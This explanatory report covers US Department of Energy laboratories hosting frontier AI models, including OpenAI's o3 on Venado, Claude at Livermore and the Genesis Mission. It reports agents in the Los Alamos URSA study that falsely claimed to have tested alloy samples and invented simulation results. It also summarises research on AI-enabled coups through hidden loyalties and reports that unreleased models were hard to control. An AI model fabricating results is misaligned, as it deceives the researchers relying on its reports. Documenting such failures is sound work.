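# Department of Energy national laboratories as government hosts for frontier AI models

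## What are the national laboratories, and why host a frontier model there?

The 17 national laboratories are research institutions that belong to the US Department of Energy (DOE), a civilian cabinet department. Their staff design nuclear weapons, study subatomic particles and new materials, and operate some of the world's largest computers. In 2025 DOE began to run and license frontier models at the laboratories for science and national security. Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build them. Hosting them at the laboratories also matters for the distribution of power, because AI companies use their strongest models before anyone else can. A public institution with its own access might keep a company's staff from being the only people with such tools.

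### Weapons laboratories and science laboratories

DOE designs, produces and maintains U.S. nuclear warheads. This is its oldest duty, and it dates back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. After the war, Congress gave the work to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. DOE, which took its present form in 1977, later inherited it. The Department of Defense sets the requirements that the warheads must meet, and it develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2024).

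The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress set up within DOE in 2000, is responsible for warheads. Its three laboratories are Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear part of every American warhead. Sandia designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and fits the weapon to the missile or aircraft that will carry it. About 33,000 people at the three laboratories worked on the weapons mission in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service.

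These weapons laboratories are also computing centers. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, they have had to judge from smaller experiments and calculation whether aging warheads would still work. That requires supercomputers and networks fit for secret data. A laboratory with both already has much of what it needs to run a large AI model on sensitive problems.

DOE's Office of Science oversees ten other laboratories and pays for most of the department's basic research, in fields from nuclear physics to biology. Argonne, near Chicago, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, are among the best known. Most of the work at these laboratories is open research, and outsiders do a good deal of it. Visiting scientists funded by other agencies or private firms use the laboratories' accelerators, reactors and X-ray sources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department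 of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Congress gave the Office of Science $8.24 billion for fiscal 2024. The NNSA, which also pays for weapons factories and naval reactors, received $25.40 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

The remaining four laboratories are under other DOE offices and do more applied work in nuclear power, fossil fuels, environmental cleanup and energy technology. One of them, the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, was called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Renames NREL*, 2025).

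### What it means that a contractor runs the site

At 16 of the 17 laboratories, the government owns the research facilities, though not always the land under them, while a university, company or consortium hires the staff and manages day-to-day operations. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself, according to a list by the laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2021). The contractors work under management and operating contracts. This type of contract also comes from the Manhattan Project, whose managers wanted the best scientists quickly and found them in universities and industry. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to a Department of Energy guide to these contracts, the intention was for contractors to carry out the agency's mission in place of civil servants.

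The managing contractors include universities and businesses. A University of Chicago company runs Argonne, Stanford has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. The consortium at Los Alamos consists of the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization.

DOE still controls the laboratories closely. According to its *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending under the contracts. At least once every five years, it reviews whether it still needs each laboratory. According to DOE's *Office of Science National Laboratories*, the Office of Science also grades its ten contractors every year, and the grade determines each contractor's fee and may earn it extra years on the contract.

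The NNSA's contractors employ about 65,500 people across its laboratories, plants and test site, according to the Department of Energy's (2025) budget request for fiscal 2026. The request for fiscal 2027 covers 1,992 federal staff to oversee them, or about one for every 33 contractor employees. So when a laboratory provides an AI model to the government, the person using it is usually a university or company employee working under federal rules. The civil servants who answer to the Secretary of Energy decide what the work is for and may never use the model themselves.

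### Why a laboratory wants a frontier model

The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026) bases its case for the laboratories on their supercomputers and scientific data, which few outsiders can match. It also describes a role for them in testing AI models for dangerous abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters and in attacks on the power grid. The laboratories are well suited to this testing because only people with the right security clearance can judge whether a model's answer about warhead design is correct, and many of them work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

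Companies also have reasons to place their models at the laboratories. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI announced an agreement with the laboratories to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. It listed disease, energy, cybersecurity and basic physics among the uses. It also listed nuclear security, and promised that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would consult on safety and that the partners would review those uses selectively.

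An older phrase in the Department of Energy's account of the laboratories suggests a further reason. It says they maintain scientific and technical capabilities "to which the government requires assured access". The idea is that some tools are too important for the government's access to depend on whether a private owner is willing to lend them. A frontier model could well be such a tool, and how assured the government's access is depends on where the model runs.

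### Three ways for a government to use a company's model

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who can run it. A government can have three different relationships to the weights.

The simplest arrangement is an account on the developer's servers. The company necessarily receives every prompt that scientists send, although a contract can restrict what it stores and which employees may read the prompts. The company can close the account in minutes. It can also replace the model with a newer one overnight or tighten the safeguards that make the model refuse certain requests, whether or not the laboratory agrees. The laboratory gets each new release immediately and doesn't need a supercomputer to run the model.

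A government can also use a copy of the model in a certified cloud, which is a commercial data center, or a sealed-off part of one, that has passed the government's security checks for sensitive or secret data. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made its model Claude available this way, on a platform run by the data company Palantir and cleared for data up to the "secret" level. The prompts stay inside the certified environment, under the government customer's control. The cloud operator keeps the machines running, and the contract sets any limits on what the operator can view.

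The question of how much control the developer keeps over such a copy reached the courts in 2026, after the Department of Defense labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its model, the company cannot see how the military uses it and has no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the government complained that the company might interfere with military operations. But the claim is consistent with how isolated networks work. A network with no outside connection can block both remote access and updates, and DevX, a technology site, notes in *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* that this leaves the vendor less able to repair faults or correct harmful behavior after delivery.

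Hosting goes a step further by placing the model's weights on a machine that the government controls, as in OpenAI's agreement for Venado. The laboratory's administrators run the model, so prompts need not leave the site and the developer cannot turn the model off remotely. The developer can still have legal rights. A license may expire or forbid certain uses, and a laboratory that ignored its terms would be in breach of contract even if the model still worked.

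| Form of access | Who can see the prompts | Who can switch it off | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account on the developer's servers | The laboratory and the developer | The developer; the government can also stop using it | The developer, at any time |
| Copy in a government-certified cloud | The government customer, and the cloud operator within the contract's limits | The cloud operator or the government | The operator, with a new version from the developer and the government's approval |
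| Weights on the government's own machine | The laboratory and DOE | The laboratory or DOE | The laboratory, if the developer supplies new weights |

The developer appears in every row of the last column. Hosting protects the government's use of a model it already has, but does nothing to secure the next one. This is a serious limit because AI is advancing so quickly. The reasoning models that OpenAI offered Los Alamos in January 2025 are far behind the frontier of December 2026. A company could weaken a laboratory hosting its model without a kill switch, by no longer sending new weights.

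Nor does any of the three forms, by itself, reach a model that the company has decided not to offer to customers at all.

### Internal-only models and the advantage of insiders

Companies have always used new models in-house before release, mostly to test them. In 2026, some of their own staff became alarmed at how far the unreleased models had moved ahead of the public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want the companies to keep all future frontier models for internal use only, while others think that training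 should stop.

Her sources are anonymous, but some evidence of the gap is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

Mills describes caution as the motive, and nobody in her account proposes to hoard a model to gain power over others. The effect on outsiders could still be much the same. If a model can find software flaws that no outside expert can find, the people who may use it can break into systems whose owners have no equal means of defense. If it speeds up AI research, those people also build the next model sooner, and the gap may widen. Outsiders would have trouble knowing how large this insider advantage was, because the only people able to measure it would work for the company.

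*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could help a very small group seize a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that the state later relies on. And a few people in an AI company or in government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons development, strategy or persuasion, and use these to gather power until nobody could stop them.

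The authors recommend that developers give several independent parties use of their strongest capabilities, so that no small group has exclusive access. Developers should also tell several such parties what the models can do and how the company is using its computing power. The authors also want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and to buy AI for military systems from more than one supplier.

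This reasoning leads to a proposal that concerns the laboratories, which is that the government should have guaranteed use of the strongest models, including those a company keeps internal, as a counterweight to the company's insiders. A public institution with the same model could look for software flaws that insiders might exploit and have them repaired. Its staff would know from experience what the model can do and could warn others. The access has to come early, because the insiders have no counterweight until it does. It also has to continue during a dispute with the company, when the public would need it most.

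One objection to hosting a model at a laboratory is that if its developers cannot reliably control it, a second copy could do harm from another site and would give thieves another target. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and keeping it at a laboratory doesn't either. Another objection is that access to the same model would not give a laboratory the same power as a company. A company can run thousands of copies at once in its own data centers, which a laboratory that shares one supercomputer among many projects cannot do.

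The Forethought paper counts heads of government and military commanders among the people who might use AI to take power, so it recommends several independent recipients. This is the hardest objection to a rule that sends every unreleased model to one agency under one president. Such a rule would end the company's monopoly but could give a stronger one to the executive, which already commands an army and a police force. The danger depends heavily on which part of the government holds the model. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies have the most experience with secret technology and the most means of coercion. The national laboratories have computers, cleared scientists and a tradition of open research, but they also design the country's nuclear weapons and answer to a member of the president's cabinet.

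## Which company models reached the laboratories in 2025, and what were they used for?

Laboratory staff were using company models before any company's weights arrived on site. In May 2024 Sandia introduced SandiaAI Chat for sensitive but unclassified questions, the first tool of its kind in the nuclear weapons complex, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2025). Argonne launched a similar service the same year, Argo, which passes employees' questions to OpenAI's models through an internal interface that doesn't store or share their data. In its first months, Argo attracted a small but growing group of scientists and operations staff, according to insideHPC's *How GenAI Is Changing Work at a National Lab* (2025).

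Argo works only while OpenAI answers its requests. In 2025 Los Alamos instead obtained a copy of an OpenAI model on its own classified supercomputer. Livermore gave its whole staff access to Anthropic's Claude that year, and nine laboratories let about 1,500 scientists try both companies' models for a day.

### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. They had been working together since July 2024 on how scientists could use AI safely in biology laboratories. The new agreement covered "o1 or another o-series model", meaning one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. This wording allowed for a newer model by the time the machine was ready, and Los Alamos got o3.

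Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said from the start that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it. OpenAI mentioned the sharing but not the classified network, and described Venado as a machine for materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics. That was a fair description in January, but it was out of date within months.

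Microsoft's role is unclear. OpenAI said it would "work with Microsoft" on the project and called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* describes the two companies as deploying the model together. But Venado is not a Microsoft machine, and Los Alamos didn't mention Microsoft when it announced in August that the model was running.

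Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado in 2024 with Nvidia chips. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Another 920 superchips have only general-purpose processors. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado ranked 19th in the world.

By the spring of 2026 it had fallen to 22nd, according to Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Keating, who visited the laboratory that January, puts its speed at about 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations per second. The ranking must use a different measure, because Livermore's Tuolumne ranked tenth in November 2024 with a peak of 0.29 exaflops, according to *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance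 Computing Systems* (2026). Keating's figure is presumably for the less precise arithmetic that is good enough for AI models but not for most physics.

In May 2025, OpenAI staff hand-delivered the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory, arriving with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox. On 8 May, the laboratory wrote that its Venado supercomputer was moving to its classified network. Mark Chadwick, an associate laboratory director, said in the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the move had always been planned but "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". On 28 August, the laboratory announced that o3 was running on the classified machine.

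Accounts differ on when Venado moved. Los Alamos said in August that it had moved "earlier this year", while Keating says it moved that month and that scientists had used the model for a wide range of research before then. If Keating is right, o3 was used on Venado for open science for up to three months before it was used for weapons work. The parallel announcement by NNSA (2025) doesn't settle the date, and it refers only to the "latest o-series" models.

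The move cut off a number of civilian scientific projects that were under way on Venado, and Vox gives this as a big reason why Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers. The first frontier model that the laboratories hosted therefore ended up inside a weapons program, and open science had to wait for another machine.

### How a model runs without an internet connection

Public accounts describe only some of the steps in running o3 on Venado, but the general method is well understood, so the laboratory's other steps can be inferred.

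The model's weights, which are ordinary computer files, first have to be brought into the laboratory. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Carrying drives in by hand means that the classified network never has to connect to an outside one, and the laboratory can inspect the files before loading them. The delivery of the drives in briefcases is the best documented step. It is not publicly known what happened to the drives afterwards, or whether OpenAI encrypted the files so that the laboratory's own administrators could not read them.

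Next, the administrators load the model across many chips. The GPU in a Grace Hopper superchip has roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory, so each copy of the trillion-weight model in this example would need at least ten superchips. Each chip holds part of the weights, and the chips exchange intermediate results for every word the model writes. Venado could hold perhaps two hundred copies of such a model if it did nothing else, but it also runs physics simulations, and Los Alamos hasn't said how it divides the machine.

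The weights also need a program to run them. OpenAI wrote its own for commercial data centers, and someone had to adapt it for a government supercomputer. Microsoft may have helped with this, but that is a guess.

According to Vox, users type questions to the model at their desks, much as they would with any chatbot. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia also use the model, so their requests must travel over a secure network that links the three sites. A server program collects the requests, groups them so that the chips can work on many at once, and returns each answer to the right person. This takes a lot of computing with a reasoning model, which may write thousands of words of working before a short answer. The number of users and any limits on their use are not public.

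The laboratory and DOE receive the prompts and take over record-keeping from OpenAI. Classified networks routinely record what their users do, so some log of the prompts probably exists, but Los Alamos has not said publicly who reads it. The only known way OpenAI can still learn how its models are used there is the promised review of nuclear security uses, which needn't involve reading prompts.

The announcements also don't describe the safeguards. A model learns in training to refuse some requests, and this behavior is part of the weights, so it would have come to Los Alamos with them. OpenAI also runs separate filters around its public models, and these would have had to be installed separately. Weapons designers have legitimate reasons to ask things that a public chatbot should refuse, so OpenAI may have supplied a more permissive version, as AI companies have done for other government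 customers.

A newer model has to go through the whole process again, starting with delivery. The old model can keep running in the meantime, and nothing in the process requires anyone to replace it. In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Los Alamos described o3 as the company's "latest" reasoning model.

There seems to be no public record of a successor to o3 on Venado since then, although a classified machine could receive one without an announcement. The public plans are for new hardware. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) presented two supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Vox had expected both to start work that summer, but in mid-July the NNSA still described them in the future tense.

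### Claude at Lawrence Livermore

Livermore's arrangement with Anthropic gave far more people access and required no supercomputer. In July 2025 the laboratory extended Claude from a pilot group to its entire staff of about 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists*. About 3,200 of them had already tried it at an event in March.

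Claude for Enterprise is a standard subscription that Anthropic also sells to large companies. Livermore's accounts are on servers the laboratory doesn't control, so access depends on Anthropic continuing the service and on the government's willingness to keep buying it, which came into question in the 2026 dispute. Anthropic didn't disclose the contract's price, length or legal form.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't state a security level. It lists single sign-on, encryption, user activity logs and access rules, which are normal controls for a large business and don't amount to a federal authorization for any particular kind of data. The announcement also mentions teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", which most likely means that people who do classified work can use Claude for the unclassified part of their jobs. A commercial subscription of this kind wouldn't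 normally reach a classified network, and Anthropic doesn't claim that this one does.

The uses Anthropic lists include analyzing data from the center at Livermore that tracks airborne releases of radioactive, chemical or biological material, as well as fusion research, 3D printing and large biological simulations. Staff also use Claude to improve code for the laboratory's supercomputers and to get through routine paperwork. The page ends by inviting other organizations to contact Anthropic's sales team. It shows that Livermore found Claude worth offering to everyone, but it gives no figures for time saved or problems solved, so it is unclear how much Claude helped.

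In a later statement about the Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed the Livermore rollout among its past projects with DOE, along with a nuclear-risk classifier it developed with the NNSA.

From late summer, a Livermore physicist with the right clearance could in principle use OpenAI's o3 on Venado for classified questions and Claude for everything else. That copy of o3 would stay the same until someone delivered a replacement, but Anthropic could improve or withdraw Claude at any time.

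### The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam

Both companies had taken part in a one-day trial on 28 February 2025, when nine laboratories held what DOE called the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". Researchers tried AI models on problems from their own work. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports that about 1,500 people attended and sent more than 20,000 prompts about more than 4,000 research questions. *It's Time to Jam*, an article by Plata and Yazak for Brookhaven National Laboratory, gives a slightly higher attendance of more than 1,600.

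Los Alamos and Livermore took part, and nearly 50 people from Sandia joined the session at Los Alamos. The other sites were Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Princeton Plasma Physics. OpenAI provided models including o3-mini and o1 pro, and Anthropic gave several of the laboratories access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scientists used the models for a day and rated their answers, and the laboratories planned to pass the feedback to the developers.

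Secretary of Energy Chris Wright attended the event at Oak Ridge with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who hoped AI would make scientists "10 times or 100 times more effective" in the coming years. The participants achieved more modest results that day, and the Brookhaven article gives specifics.

Paul Baity, a researcher at Brookhaven, asked a model to add a new kind of particle to an open-source physics simulation. It wrote the basic definition quickly but got the particle's spin wrong and failed to identify which other files needed changing. Baity had working code by the end of the day. He concluded that for moderately complex tasks, guiding the model probably takes as long as doing them by hand.

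His colleague Chuntian Cao wanted to improve a simulation of how water scatters X-rays. The model explained the standard method correctly and produced values that matched the databases, but it made little progress on the unsolved part. Another colleague, Kuan-Chieh Hsu, didn't achieve his goal either, though he found the model very good at collecting and summarizing information.

Other researchers were happier with the models. At Los Alamos, the mathematician Russell Bent had a model summarize the literature on running natural gas networks efficiently. It found many of the known formulations and then wrote code that he could have put straight into his own software, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). Nancy Washton, a chemist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said in the laboratory's *Researchers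 Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) that she could do five times as much work with AI, though this was her impression and nobody timed her work.

Across these reports, the models did well when the answer was already in the literature or the task was a small, well-defined piece of code, and badly when the problem was new or involved a large body of unfamiliar software. But the laboratories' press offices chose which participants to quote, and the participants used models from early 2025, which today's models far surpass.

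### What did anyone measure?

Pacific Northwest promised a follow-up report with findings from the Jam. The best published numbers come from a smaller rehearsal at Argonne on 1 November 2024. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the rehearsal as part of a wider method for judging AI research assistants. Argonne researchers brought scientific problems to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, through Argo. The organizers recorded 180 conversations and asked the participants to rate the model on five scales at the end.

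| Researchers' view of o1-preview | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Models like it are "very important" or "critical" to the team's success | 82% |
| It improves productivity noticeably or significantly | 59% |
| Its contribution is comparable to that of a PhD student or postdoc | 51% |
| Its solutions are strong or exceptional | 50% |
| Its solutions are notably novel or groundbreaking | 21% |

Four in five of the volunteers thought their teams needed such models, but only one in five had seen one produce something really new. They gave these opinions after a single session, and no comparison group solved the same problems without AI. The productivity figure therefore shows only how many people felt they worked faster.

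Cappello and colleagues also used Meta's Llama 3.3 model to grade 125 of the conversations on 29 scientific skills. Llama rated o1-preview highly for its knowledge and its ability to suggest hypotheses, but poorly for weighing evidence and designing experiments. They treat this grading as a proof of concept that still needs human checking, since AI graders tend to give scores that are too high.

In a separate exercise, researchers asked several models to rediscover the design of a recent prize-winning computing system. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key idea, and o1-preview needed one. The comparison measures progress between the models, but only on one problem whose solution had already been published.

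A firmer result comes from Los Alamos. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of AI agents built there, programs that let a language model plan a project, search the web, write code and run it. The researchers tested the agents on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers crush a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. A capsule's designer chooses the thickness of each layer and runs a simulation to check the choice. Detailed simulations can take hours or days on a large supercomputer, so a method that needs fewer of them saves a great deal of time.

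The team gave the agents a published paper on capsule design and asked them to adapt the idea to a different laser setup. One agent settled on a starting design after a critic and a simulated competitor had criticized it. A second agent simulated the design, looked at the result and tried to improve on it, repeating this ten times. In the main run, where OpenAI's o1 chose the designs, the first design produced no fusion, but within ten simulations the agents had found one close to the best possible.

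The usual method for such problems is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the designs tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. Starting from a small random set of designs, its best run took 47 simulations to do as well. With a larger starting set, the method took 65 simulations by the paper's count, although the paper's own components add up to 68.

An AI model from a private company achieved this roughly fivefold reduction. Some of the advantage came from the agents having the earlier paper and a target yield in their instructions, while the statistical method started from random guesses. The team reports only three runs with AI agents. The simulation was also one-dimensional, so it treats the capsule as a perfect sphere and leaves out the ripples between layers that can ruin a real implosion.

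Grosskopf and colleagues are unusually open about failures. When they asked the agents to find new metal alloves for use at low temperatures, the agents claimed to have cast, welded and tested samples, and kept claiming it after the team told them they couldn't. In another case, the link to the fusion simulation was broken. The agent detected the fault, invented plausible results and reported a successful design. Grosskopf and colleagues warn that someone who reads only the final summary could easily miss this, and they want a log of the agents' actions that doesn't depend on the language model's own account.

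Other teams have gone further with the same approach. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes a second Los Alamos system that took design goals in plain English, ran a more sophisticated fusion code and refined the capsule until it reached ignition in simulation. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* describes agents at Livermore that studied the ripples the one-dimensional model ignores, with all the evaluations running on Tuolumne. Agents were therefore directing work on a weapons laboratory's supercomputer by early 2026. An agent can query a model hosted elsewhere, so this does not establish that a company's weights were on the machine.

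None of this shows how Venado was used, because the URSA paper doesn't place its experiments there and several of its agents rely on web searches, which a machine on an isolated network can't make. The evidence for Venado is limited to its stated purposes. Los Alamos said it would use the machine to study how plutonium ages, which is part of the laboratory's long-standing work on aging warheads, and to ensure effective guardrails against biological threats.

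Even these purposes are those of Venado as a whole, which runs simulations as well as o3. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that the laboratory could take a weapon, give it a defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways". He was describing simulation, which weapons laboratories did long before language models existed. o3 also can't have contributed to the breakthroughs in materials, medicine and power grids that Los Alamos credits to Venado's first year, because that year ended before o3 arrived.

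Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI might help find a high explosive that is safer to drop, or weapon parts that are cheaper to make. Those were hopes in January 2026, and any results may well be secret. The strongest public sign that o3 was useful on Venado is the demand for it, which Grider said was overwhelming from the start. Grider added, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

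## What is the Genesis Mission, and what access to models does it bring?

Before November 2025, each laboratory made its own arrangements for company models. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to connect the laboratories' computers, data and AI models on a single platform. DOE wants the mission to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

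In the program's first year, DOE chose 297 research projects, other agencies including the Department of Defense joined, and companies pledged support worth $2.5 billion. The program has also made company models easier to access from the laboratories. But these are mostly models and tools that the companies already sell, and none of the published offers includes a model that its developer keeps internal.

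### What the executive order requires

Executive Order 14363, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), splits leadership between DOE and the White House. DOE builds and runs the platform. The Secretary of Energy carries out the mission within the department and may give day-to-day management to a senior political appointee, a job that went to Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership", which includes coordinating other agencies and issuing guidance on national objectives, so the White House has a large say in the platform's purpose.

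The order calls the platform the American Science and Security Platform. It is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and secure commercial clouds with simulation programs, design tools, AI agents and robotic laboratories. It is also to include data, which the order treats as the government's main advantage. According to the order, the federal government has the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. DOE is to add open data, companies' proprietary data and synthetic data from its own computers.

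DOE would use the data to train foundation models for particular sciences, large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field. AI agents would use those models to propose hypotheses, test them in simulation and, where possible, run experiments in robotic laboratories. The order does not require DOE to host a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT, or a company to supply one.

Companies take part as "external partners" that bring advanced AI, data, computing power or scientific expertise. DOE must write standard partnership agreements, including ones on data use and model sharing. The partnerships must protect federal research assets and maximize public benefit. Outsiders who use the platform have to pass vetting and follow uniform rules on cybersecurity, classified information and exports.

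*White House Orders AI for Science*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the Genesis Mission as sharing US data and resources with top AI companies. The laboratories may get better models, and the companies may get to work with data and scientists they couldn't find elsewhere.

The order does not settle who will own any discoveries, but it requires DOE to write policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization, including for inventions from experiments directed by AI. Suppose an agent built on a company's model uses federal data to design a new alloy, and a university team makes it at a national laboratory. The university, the laboratory's contractor and the AI company might all claim a share. The order sets no deadline for these policies, although it sets dates for much of DOE's other work.

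| Deadline | What DOE had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available, including those of industry partners |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments and manufacturing directed by AI |
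| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an initial working platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on the platform, its users and measurable scientific advances |

### What DOE showed in July

According to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026), DOE published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. That date fits the schedule, which gave the White House 30 days to review and expand DOE's proposals.

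The demonstration came on 22 July, a month early, at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that it followed several delays and false starts, and that some of the audience were disappointed because it was a pre-recorded video. The video showed researchers choosing a model and connecting it to simulation agents and laboratory data. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge said the main problem her colleagues had tackled was single sign-on, which lets people from many institutions enter the platform with their home credentials. Every laboratory has its own accounts and security rules, and Tourassi called single sign-on an administrative challenge as well as a technical one.

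There was working software behind the video. In May, *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) described what particle physicists could already use in the American Science Cloud, a network of computers, data and models that is a central part of the platform. It had a common register for DOE's data, a way to send jobs remotely to the supercomputer centers at Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne, and a gateway to AI models from industry. Only people at DOE laboratories could log in then.

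Whether this met the August deadline depends on how strictly one reads the order. DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" a first version on one challenge, and it showed an early version in time. But the user guide, which dates from after the first awards, lists agentic workflows, data discovery and model evaluations as planned but not yet active. Agents that run research workflows are the main idea of the order, so the platform still lacked a good part of what it was meant to provide.

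### How researchers reach the models

American Science Cloud's guide, *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, explains how researchers can use company models through a chat page, a basic tool for building agents, or an interface for their own programs. A researcher logs in, picks a model and generates a key, which works like a password for the researcher's software. The gateway passes each request to the model and counts the usage against the project's allowance. Researchers don't have to wait for their institution to buy each model separately, which is one of the advantages promoted in the video.

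There are fewer users than the announcements suggest. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reports that the first funding round gives 342 organizations access to the American Science Cloud. But the guide limits the gateway to "Phase I" teams, the smaller of the program's two kinds of project, and each team needs separate approval. American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* applies the same limit to the whole cloud. Taken literally, this would exclude laboratory scientists who aren't on one of those teams.

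DOE hasn't specified where the company models behind the gateway run. Childers lists LiteLLM, an open-source program that sends requests to many models in a common format, but it works equally well with models on a company's servers and models on DOE's own machines. The companies' contributions include tokens, the small units of text by which developers measure usage, and a laboratory would have little need for these if it held the models' weights. So most of the company models are probably on commercial servers. If they are, the gateway is a larger version of Argo, and the developer or a cloud operator can still end the service.

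The laboratories do host weaker models that nobody can withdraw. Argonne's inference service runs trained models for other people without using commercial clouds. Researchers at eight other laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories, can use it, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). Its models include OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, whose weights anyone may download, and Argonne's own AuroraGPT, as ExecutiveGov reports. DOE is also developing open-weight models for science, the first with the company Arcee.

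Some laboratories offer both kinds of access. Berkeley Lab's CBorg portal lets staff choose between commercial models in company clouds and open models on the laboratory's own computers. Berkeley could fall back on the open models if a company withdrew its own, though the open models CBorg lists are much less capable than today's frontier models.

The platform is also meant to serve classified work eventually. The Department of Energy's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet* describes a system for open, restricted and classified environments that spans all 17 laboratories. The gateway's guide describes only the version for research teams that have received awards, so Venado remains the clearest public example of a classified DOE machine running a frontier model.

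### What the four main developers offer

On 18 December 2025, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (Department of Energy, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among them, but not Meta. All 24 had signed memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent, and each had either expressed interest in the program or already had projects with DOE. The list doesn't specify what each organization would provide.

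Anthropic gave the most detail about its plans. It wants to provide Claude and a team of engineers, who would build agents for DOE's most important problems. The engineers would also connect Claude to scientific instruments and write "Skills", packages of instructions that teach the model a specialized task. The work would focus on energy, biology and scientific productivity. One proposal is to let Claude search 50 years of DOE research for ideas and patterns that people have missed.

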